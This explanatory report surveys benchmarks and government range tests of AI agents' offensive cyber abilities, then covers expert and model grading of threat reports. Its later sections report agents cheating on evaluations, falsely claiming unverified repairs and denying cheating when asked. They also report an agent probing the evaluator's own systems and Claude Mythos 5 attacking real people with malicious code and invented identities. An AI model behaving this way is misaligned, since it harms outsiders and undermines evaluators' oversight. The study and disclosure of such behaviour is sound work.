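Memorization is hard to rule out for the newest models. Wang and colleagues compared how often models reproduced CyberGym flaws disclosed before and after the end of each model's training data, and found no significant difference for the 2025 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. But the newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so the same comparison is impossible for a model with more recent training data.

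Even if memorization helped somewhat, the rise from about 20% to over 90% is too large to dismiss. A security team or an intruder with a short, correct report of a memory flaw can now expect a good agent to turn it into a working test. The score doesn't measure how often the agent would have found the flaw without the report.

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its flaws from public CVE records, which are messier than Google's. AI agents did most of the construction. One got the old program to build, another triggered the flaw, and a third isolated the repair. This cost $0.87 per flaw on average, and 200 of 898 candidates made it into the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at most 18.0% of these flaws and repaired at most 34.0%.

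Both figures are probably too high for CVEs in general. The benchmark excludes flaws that the construction agents could not trigger, so the hardest cases are missing. It also counts a repair as successful if the program builds and the triggering input no longer works, without testing whether the program still does its job. Small differences between models also mean little. When Lee and colleagues ran one agent five times with the same model, its average success rate was 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.9%.

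### Flaws that crash nothing

A sanitizer would never detect a hard-coded password in a booking program used by clinics, because the program runs normally when an intruder logs in with it. To test an agent on flaws like this, someone has to define a successful attack on each system, which is slow and keeps the benchmarks small.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 flaws in web applications, all with a CVSS score of at least 9.0. The researchers spent 5 to 24 hours on each. The agent attacks an isolated copy of the application, and a grading program checks for any of eight kinds of damage, such as an unreachable website or an altered database. The agent therefore has to achieve something an attacker would want, which goes further than reproducing a failure. At first, the best agents succeeded on 13% of the flaws when given a published description and five attempts.

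By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks, according to results collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026). That run used the first version of CVE-Bench, and a later audit found problems with its grading. The current version fixes these problems and replaces one of the success criteria, so the 90% is not comparable with newer scores. Still, grading faults alone seem unlikely to explain the rise from 13%.

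*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws in 25 systems, for which organisations had paid outside researchers bug bounties of $10 to $30,485. One flaw let a customer of a platform for AI developers delete another customer's project. Agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks. The highest success rates were 12.5% for finding a flaw without hints, 67.5% for exploiting a given flaw (using it in an attack), and 90% for repairing one. The agent with the highest success rate at finding flaws found ones worth $3,720 in bounties, and the most valuable set of repairs was worth $14,422. These sums are based on what organisations paid for reports and repairs, which may differ greatly from the damage an attack would have done.

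To count as finding a flaw, an agent's attack must work on the current system and fail on at least one copy in which the testers have repaired a known flaw. This shows which flaw the agent used, even if nothing crashed. The attack also counts if it breaks one of the testers' general checks, for example by taking the server down. An attack on a previously unknown flaw might therefore not count if it broke none of the general checks, even though that flaw would be the most valuable find for a defender.

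### From discovery to repair

The benchmarks so far mostly test one step at a time. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, gave agents the whole job on 920 old flaws in 139 projects: find a flaw without a description, prove it with an input and repair it without breaking the developers' tests. In a separate, easier run, the agents received the triggering input and only had to write the repair. Each attempt had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes. The success rates, in per cent:

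| Model | Repair, with the input given | Finds and proves any flaw | Also repairs it | Repair also covers the flaw on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 47.4 | 43.8 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 26.2 |

Once these agents had found a flaw, they nearly always produced a repair that passed, so their success depended mainly on finding flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than GPT-5.4 in the main comparison, which had a cost limit, mostly because of its higher price. Without the limit, it did about as well as GPT-5.4.

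Any flaw counts as a success in the third and fourth columns, and many of these projects have several. The last column is more relevant to defenders. In about four cases out of five, the recorded flaw remained after the agent's work. A score of 66% is therefore more useful to an attacker, who needs only one way in, than to a defender, who has to worry about all of them.

The largest trial of the whole process was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had hidden 63 flaws in well-known open-source software written in C and Java. Most were new variations on old flaws, so that models could not answer from memory. Together the systems found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection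 point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA first reported 70 hidden flaws in the final, so some accounts give 77% and 61%. The systems also found some real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

The cost was about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, whether it is a triggering input, a repair, a verdict on somebody else's bug report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, including $82,000 on language models. That comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. This estimate is high because seven teams were paying to search the same code, but it leaves out the cost of the engineers who had spent two years building the systems.

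Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the final's records and ran their own experiments to see what the language models had contributed. Under laboratory conditions, ordinary fuzzing without a language model found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Many of these required an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF file containing a form, which random changes almost never produce. In most cases, the system also had information about which lines of code had recently changed and could concentrate on those.

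The team ranking is much less informative. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, mainly because its system kept running. Two strong rivals stalled partway through, probably after one project filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had worked reliably throughout. A company choosing such a tool should test it on its own largest and most awkward software before comparing detection rates.

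### What running the code cannot settle

A triggering input proves that something is wrong, but people still have to sort the results. One system in the final submitted more than 1,200 inputs that all triggered the same flaw. In a search of live projects for the CyberGym paper, GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, and manual analysis of them found 22 distinct flaws. Automatic sorting that is too coarse merges separate flaws into one, and some of them never get repaired.

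Some real flaws also fail the check. One in the final appeared only when the program ran the same input a second time, so systems that ran each input once threw away correct findings. An empty list of findings is even weaker evidence that a program has no flaws, since the agent may just have failed to write an input that triggers one.

The tests that check a repair have to be ones the agent cannot alter. Shi and colleagues locked the test files against editing and found that in some failed runs the agent had announced a successful repair without verifying it. A security team that relies on the agent's own summary loses most of the benefit of executable checks.

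The checks are weakest for repairs, because the developers' tests cover only part of what a program is supposed to do. Zhang, Park and colleagues had two experts review repairs from two reference agents that had passed every automatic check. The experts found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 repairs (38%) were wrong, as were 26 of 57 (46%) from a simpler agent. Some of the wrong repairs hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds, and others closed only one of several routes to the flaw. The better systems in the competition tested each repair against more inputs or had a model review it, but about 16% to 21% of their repairs were still wrong.

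Those agents date from 2025, and Shi and colleagues describe only a small fraction of the repairs in their own study as shallow. But they were looking for a narrower fault, a guard added at the point of the crash that leaves the cause untouched. The expert review also caught changes in behaviour that don't cause a crash. One repair to an image library stopped the crash and passed the tests, but the library then got the colours wrong along the edges of pictures.

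## Government and academic tests on simulated attacks

Besides finding a flaw in a program, someone attacking an organisation usually has to move through an unfamiliar network, from the first machine they break into to the one that holds the data. Evaluators test these abilities with capture-the-flag puzzles, which mostly require one skill at a time, and with cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks. The leading models now solve most of the puzzles, so the ranges have become the more informative test.

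### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Security specialists compete in teams to solve security puzzles. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) turned 40 such puzzles from four professional-level competitions into *Cybench*, a benchmark for agents. Each puzzle has a short description, some files and often a server with a deliberate weakness. The agent works at a command line and exploits the weakness to obtain a string called the flag. A program checks for that exact string and scores the attempt 1 or 0, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. The researchers also wrote a solution script for every puzzle to make sure it could be solved.

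Each puzzle's difficulty is the time the first human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, agents running the best models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, solved only puzzles that a human team had solved within 11 minutes. Competition times are a better measure of difficulty than a tester's guess, but they come from the fastest of many teams, so an ordinary professional would need longer.

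A score of 0 doesn't show how far an agent got, so Zhang, Perry and colleagues also broke each puzzle into a series of questions, the last of which asks for the flag. In one puzzle, a login page protected by one-time passwords, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions. It found the flag but could not say which file contained the flaw in the password check, so it scored 4/5 for the questions and 1 for the flag. A flag found this way is weaker evidence of ability than one found without help, because the questions tell the agent what to look for.

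By 2026, even the cheap DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86% of the puzzles in Kassianik and colleagues' tests, which leaves little room to separate the strongest models. Some of that score may reflect memorized solutions. Nearly half of the puzzles were too new to be in the training data of most models tested in 2024, but newer models may have trained on them.

### From puzzles to networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before and after their release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's suite of 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

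Even an expert puzzle leaves out most of the planning in a real intrusion, where the attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines, keep track of what they have learned and recover when something fails. To measure this, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which the designers planted an attack route. The agent has to take data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so a run that stalls halfway still earns a score. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

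In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the share of attacks a model completes. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 96% of the time and one failure ends the attack, it finishes 27% of its attempts (0.96³²). At 98% per step, it finishes 52%. This calculation is rough, because real agents can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others, but it shows why the average number of steps completed is worth reporting alongside the number of complete runs.

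A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Anthropic also gave this version to its Project Glasswing partners, who were using the model to find flaws in their own software. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ this much in the newer one's favour by chance almost one time in five. Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of progress. The earlier version never completed it, and the later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

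AISI says that in the earlier failure on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the result did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment. A range produces a single outcome for a long chain of tasks, and a failure near the start leaves the later tasks untested.

The cap on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) may also have limited Mythos Preview's performance. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and the model was still making progress when it reached that cap.

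The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. The agent starts with access to it, and nothing happens if an action sets off an alarm. AISI concluded from the model's success that it could attack similar networks on its own, but that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

### The pace of improvement

To compare models over time, AISI converts their results on the narrow tasks into a time horizon. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds a fixed share of the time. At 80% reliability, a horizon of one hour means the model completes about four out of five tasks that would take an expert an hour.

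In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had gone well beyond both trends, and that it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun.

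The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an independent estimate similar to AISI's. The research firm Lyptus Research, working with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019. This supports the rough size of AISI's figure, but both groups use the same kind of calculation, so a fault in the method would affect both estimates.

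One such fault appears when models solve nearly all the tasks, as The Decoder notes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done with AISI's narrow suite. A model's horizon then lies somewhere beyond the longest tasks, so any figure for it is a guess. The token limit, by contrast, makes the horizon understate what someone with a bigger token budget could do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the February estimate as applying to a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what AISI allows on its ranges.

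For planning, the track record of the forecasts matters more than the exact doubling time. AISI has had to raise its forecasts repeatedly in 2026. It also estimates that an open-weight model it tested is only four to seven months behind the leading models.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next large range, Zero Energy, was supposed to last longer. It took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. The Centre has since urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

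The main change from The Last Ones to Zero Energy is that the designers did not plant a route for the agent to find. They followed many standard defensive practices, including encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automatic protection on individual computers. The agent's one goal was to take control of the research section, and it received no hints about how to do so.

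In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. The times and costs below come from AISI's technical report, as summarised in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
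| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its result of zero is less conclusive than it appears.

Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that time with the five months of human work on the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those months were spent building the range. A fair comparison would use the time skilled human attackers need to complete the same test.

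AISI was most struck that the models treated the defences as a research problem. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This approach probably matters most when no known weakness is available, and it makes it less likely that the models were just repeating attacks from their training data.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The computers had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. The testers had turned off one group of Windows protections that didn't work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

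The network was also misconfigured, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. They had no login details, but AISI describes their position as similar to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence of how well the models can move through a network and take control of it, but much weaker evidence of how well they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

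Other conditions made the task harder, or at least less like what a determined attacker would face. The models had no internet access and no human to steer them, and better supporting software or a bigger budget might have improved their results. AISI therefore calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for the models' general ability, but because of the set-up error, the same models could have done worse on a correctly configured Zero Energy.

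Twelve successes in twelve runs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. More importantly, all twelve runs took place on one small network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can defeat that network reliably, but testing it on twelve different networks would give a much better estimate of how often it would succeed elsewhere.

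OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the released version came with tighter safeguards for risky security requests and extra vetting for customers who want fewer restrictions. This answers the worry that any subscriber can repeat the test, but it does not change AISI's finding about what the model can do without those safeguards.

### Cheating on the tests

Checking for the flag makes scoring simple, but it doesn't show how an agent got the flag. In a hacking test, an inventive solution can be hard to tell from an illegitimate one. AISI distinguishes them using a scope for each task and a set of rules. An agent cheats if it goes outside the scope or breaks a rule to take a shortcut to the goal.

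In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models try to cheat. A separate language model read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning where available, and marked attempts to cheat. AISI adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had found by hand. It may still miss some attempts, so the rates are lower bounds.

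Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports how often five models cheated over 475 runs each. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Without being told to cheat, the models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

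These are attempts, and mainly the successful ones would distort a score. Suppose a model solves half of its puzzles without cheating and tries to cheat in a tenth of its runs. If every attempt succeeded undetected in a run that would otherwise have failed, the model's score would rise from 50% to 60%. That is enough to change a ranking, but it could not make a poor model look excellent. AISI's staff read the records behind its published capability results and say that, as far as they know, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

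Other evaluators have had more trouble with cheating. CAISI searched its past transcripts and found cases where models had successfully looked up published answers. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected the independent evaluator METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cutting off internet access prevents look-ups, but an agent can still attack the wrong machine.

Asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace reading the record of what it did. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, since it often didn't mention the shortcut. In some cases, the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

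An agent given an unsolvable task can try to act outside the test. In one test that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, the model used an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt failed and set off an alert. Running a known solution before each test, as Zhang, Perry and colleagues do, would catch many such errors, but a range with no planted route, such as Zero Energy, has no known solution to run.

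### The test that reached real people

Later that month, agents in another AISI test went further and acted against people outside the test. AISI was comparing two ranges and ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had left the internet connection open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the machines and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

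AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert human rather than on any technical barrier.

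Since the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such an action, or about 21%. This is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate because the nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online.

The test was part of the cause. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs, agents went beyond their limits even though they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

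The agent may also have mistaken the people it dealt with for part of the simulation. AISI could not determine this from the original records, so it replayed the scenario. Its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately, the model often called such an attack harmful. These results make simple confusion a less likely explanation, although a model in a test may not believe what it is told about who is real.

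Anthropic called its model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising tests better, and it is hard to know how much would carry over to ordinary use.

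Because of the incident, AISI staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. A test without internet access may understate what a model would achieve for a real attacker, who can look things up and download tools. Given what happened in July, that drawback seems acceptable, at least until evaluators can let an agent read from the internet without letting it act there.

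### Attacks on defended organisations

A range result shows that a model can take over at least one network of a certain kind, without human help and at a known cost. For an attacker, the cost matters almost as much as the success rate, so even a low rate would not be very reassuring. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a hypothetical success rate of one real network in 20, and each attempt cost the $168 it typically needed on Zero Energy, each success would cost about $3,400. The figure would be higher if failed attempts cost more than successful ones.

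The largest gap in the evidence concerns detection. On Zero Energy, nothing limited how much noise an agent could make. If an attack on a monitored network takes 20 actions, each with a 10% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). An alert is only useful if somebody acts on it, and analysts at a busy security operations centre have thousands of others to review. Still, a median of 15 hours gives a team that watches its network around the clock a reasonable chance to step in, though not a clinic where nobody reads the logs over the weekend.

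The little evidence available on stealth suggests that it has not improved along with other abilities. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on short, separate tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evading detection, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved every completed run of Zero Energy, while Sol solved none. That gain came with almost no improvement in evasion, so it could be much smaller on a monitored network. Short tasks are also a poor guide to long attacks, since Sol failed every run of Zero Energy despite scoring 94% on the short network attacks.

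Irregular and AISI seem to disagree about well-protected targets, probably because they use the word "hardened" differently. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, and the same model beat it every time. Zero Energy had strong controls, but it also had the missing updates, the disabled Windows protections and the mistake that opened up its internal systems.

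The definition matters because OpenAI rates a model's security risk as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support this rating for the Astra models. The results support the "general goal" and "new kind of attack" parts well, but it is more debatable whether one flawed range is enough to support the "hardened targets" part. Still, a company deciding on precautions has good reason not to wait for a perfect test.

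Real organisations also differ from the range in ways that could help attackers or defenders. Most use cloud services, which Zero Energy lacks. They have more machines and older systems, which give an intruder more possible ways in but also make the network harder to navigate. Their employees can be tricked, but may also notice that something is odd. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a skilled person could judge when to limit activity to avoid detection.

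AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Tests on these ranges would be the most informative about defended organisations. Their results will be harder to interpret than those from Zero Energy, because they will depend on the defenders as well as the model. A model that gets past a tired night shift might fail against a better-staffed team or a defending agent that runs on the same model.

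## Expert grading of threat reports and security policies

A program can check whether an agent has found a flag or crashed a server, but no program can reliably tell a good threat report from a bad one. Two analysts can describe the same break-in in different words and both be right. A policy can mention every topic in a standard and still be useless to the staff who have to follow it. Someone therefore has to read and judge the text, which is slow and expensive. The result also depends on who the judges are, and many papers barely describe them.

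### What judges look for

Measuring how closely a text matches a reference is cheaper than using a judge. ROUGE counts the word sequences that two texts share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of their words. Chen and colleagues used neither in CyberThreat-Eval, their benchmark of threat-intelligence work, and they illustrate why with two summaries of an article about a Russian group called Water Gamayun. The summaries had almost equal BERTScores (0.710 and 0.715), and the shorter one had a slightly higher ROUGE score (0.342 against 0.306). But an expert found the shorter one too sparse to act on. The longer one includes an explanation of what the group's tools do and advice to install Microsoft's update.

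Some of the extra length is background that the article doesn't contain, such as how long the group has been active. An analyst may want this background, but someone has to check it against another source.

Judges mostly check whether a text is accurate and whether it leaves out anything important. They may also ask whether a reader could act on it and whether it suits the organisation, since even good advice on protecting factory machinery doesn't help a clinic. *From Backlog Items to Security Guidance* (2026) tested suitability by having interviewees rate 24 suggestions from a tool that finds the security requirements relevant to a software team's planned work. For one infrastructure task, one recommendation scored 5 out of 5 while others scored 1. Many suggestions were also too long to read during planning, which made their completeness partly a drawback.

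### Agreement between graders

If two experts give the same report very different marks, neither mark is much use. The simplest check is how often graders agree, but this can be misleadingly high because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two analysts each approve 90 of 100 reports and reach the same verdict on 90 of them. If each had picked 10 reports to reject at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

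Researchers often use a language model as the grader because there is too much text for experts to grade. Chen and colleagues had four models each write two texts about each of 412 articles, producing 3,296 texts that each needed six marks. GPT-4o gave the marks, following rules that senior security experts had helped to write. Experts reviewed its judgements on about 100 example articles, and the team revised the rules over two rounds. By the end, GPT-4o and the experts agreed more than 95% of the time.

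This is weaker support than it seems. The experts were reviewing marks that GPT-4o had already given and justified, and accepting a reasonable-looking 4 is easier than arriving at a 4 independently. The 95% is not corrected for chance, and Chen and colleagues do not explain whether a 3 and a 4 count as agreement. A better test would have experts grade new texts without seeing the model's marks. Some of those texts should be graded by more than one expert, because a model can hardly be expected to match experts more closely than they match one another. The paper also sometimes attributes GPT-4o's marks to "expert judges".

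*Comparing GenAI platforms on cybersecurity management task performances*, a 2025 study, used only language models as graders. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude each wrote a realistic scenario, with guidelines, for a task a security manager might face. All five then graded every text, including their own, for relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity. Claude's text averaged 9.3 out of 10, Gemini's 9.0, Meta AI's 8.9, ChatGPT's 8.7 and Copilot's 8.5.

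The differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this means only that the marks varied between texts by more than chance would explain. If all five assistants give higher marks to the same kind of orderly, confident prose, they can agree on which text is best and all be wrong. One text per assistant is also too few to rank the products. A manager can learn almost nothing about whether any of these texts is good enough to use from marks that all lie between 8.5 and 9.3.

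### Threat reports from triage to draft

CyberThreat-Eval is more informative because most of its answers come from the daily work of professional analysts. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested GPT-4o and o3-mini. They also tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had trained further on security data from the analysts' company. All these models are now several generations old.

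The first stage is triage. Analysts had sorted 488 articles into useful and useless, and given the useful ones a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5, using a table of threats and targets. For example, a phishing campaign against a whole country gets a 1, and the defacement of one company's website gets a 3.

Based on the models' recall figures, the analysts appear to have accepted 99 articles. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o accepted 98 of these and 175 useless ones, for a precision of 36%. Chen and colleagues warn that accepting too many articles can add to analysts' work. But a team that now reads all 488 articles would have to read only 273 and would miss one good one, which seems reasonable for a first filter.

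Giving GPT-4o the full articles made it less selective. It accepted all 99 useful articles and 227 useless ones, and used more than three times as many tokens. The models' priority scores matched the analysts' only 55 to 60% of the time and were about half a point too high on average, which apparently means that the models underrated the urgency.

In the second stage, deep search, a model starts from one article and searches for other pages on the same incident. Chen and colleagues tested this on 55 articles, using a language model to judge whether each page added anything new. GPT-4o looked at an average of 6.2 pages per incident, of which 3.5 were useful. GPT-4o with further training looked at 1.75 pages, of which 0.38 were useful.

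The extra training probably made GPT-4o worse at searching. Only 22% of the pages picked by the further-trained model were useful, compared with 57% for the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the further-trained models may be more selective because they already know more, but in that case a larger share of the pages they picked should have been useful. The bar for "useful" was low, since any new fact counted, and the score did not measure whether a page was trustworthy.

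The final stage is drafting the report, which needs indicators of compromise. These are technical traces such as the address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Of the indicators GPT-4o extracted, 82% were correct, compared with 85% for o3-mini. The errors matter if a security team blocks everything on the list. In one case, a model labeled the identifier of a software change as the fingerprint of a malicious file.

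The models did much worse at labelling the attackers' behaviour with ATT&CK techniques. GPT-4o's precision was 28% and its recall 23%, an F1 score of about 0.25. In CTIConnect, the newer GPT-5 scored 0.83 from memory on a similar task, but it was labelling passages instead of whole articles. Some of the gap must come from GPT-5 being a better model, and some from GPT-4o having to find the relevant sentences in a long text. Some may also come from differences in analysts' judgement about which techniques apply. Chen and colleagues don't report how often two analysts chose the same labels, so it is hard to know what a very good score would be.

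Narrowing the choice first can improve the labels. *TechniqueRAG* searches for candidate techniques and uses a language model to re-rank them before another model, trained on a limited number of examples, picks the labels. It re-ranks the candidates because an ordinary search tool returns too many irrelevant ones, as in CTIConnect.

Reports also need prose. For each of the 412 articles, the models wrote a profile of the attacker and an account of how the attack happened. These are some of the average marks that GPT-4o gave as the grader:

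| Mark out of 5 | Attacker profile, GPT-4o | Attacker profile, o3-mini | Cause of attack, GPT-4o | Cause of attack, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Clarity | 2.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

GPT-4o gave its own profiles very low marks, so it doesn't seem to have favoured them. Explaining how an attack happened was easier than explaining who did it, probably because the article usually describes the attack in detail but not the group's history. Clarity always got a higher mark than accuracy, so a clear draft may need as much checking as an unclear one.

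The marks for the attacker profiles written by o3-mini and the further-trained GPT-4o differ by no more than 0.001 on each of the six criteria. Two different models would almost never score so similarly over 412 texts, so somebody may have copied one set of figures into the wrong column. Until this is resolved, both o3-mini's marks and the finding that further training greatly improved GPT-4o's profiles are doubtful.

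### What the analysts added

The analysts' main complaint was that the drafts were too thin, and a typical comment called a text "generally accurate but sparse". One model described WIRTE in a single line as an espionage group linked to Hamas. The experts' version also included when the group became active, whom it targets and how it usually gains access.

This complaint doesn't fit the marking scheme very well, because the scheme defines accuracy and completeness by comparison with the original article, and the analysts wanted facts from outside it. A model that adds such facts will produce more statements that the grader can't check.

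Chen and colleagues then built the Threat Research Agent, which gathers sources, drafts a report with citations and checks technical details against databases such as VirusTotal, a public service for examining suspicious files. Analysts at the company use it and correct its drafts. In a case about hijacked MikroTik routers, the agent found that many of the devices came with a built-in administrator account and a blank password, which the reviewing analyst had missed despite reading several articles. In another case, where the attackers' identity was uncertain, a reviewer praised the draft for expressing that uncertainty well, but a similar draft "pulled 'too much' in".

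These comments come from the division that developed the tool, and Chen and colleagues chose which ones to print. The measured gains are also smaller than some passages in the paper suggest. In the text, the precision of indicators rises by 26 percentage points, but in the results it rises by 2 to 5. The 26 may be a slip for 2.6, the rise for GPT-4o. Achieving that 2.6-point rise took almost four times as much processing time. For ATT&CK labels, o3-mini's precision rose from 35% to 42%, while its recall fell from 18% to 16%.

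A database check also has limits, because an attacker's new file will often be missing from the database. An analyst therefore can't assume that an unconfirmed file fingerprint is wrong. In one sample report, VirusTotal confirmed one of four fingerprints and had no record of the other three. The tool reasonably kept all four and noted which one it had confirmed.

### Confidence and consistency

A wrong label does less harm if the report marks it as uncertain. The Threat Research Agent marks each ATT&CK label as high or medium confidence, and a simple test could count how many of the "high" labels are right. Chen and colleagues don't report this number, but their results allow a rough estimate.

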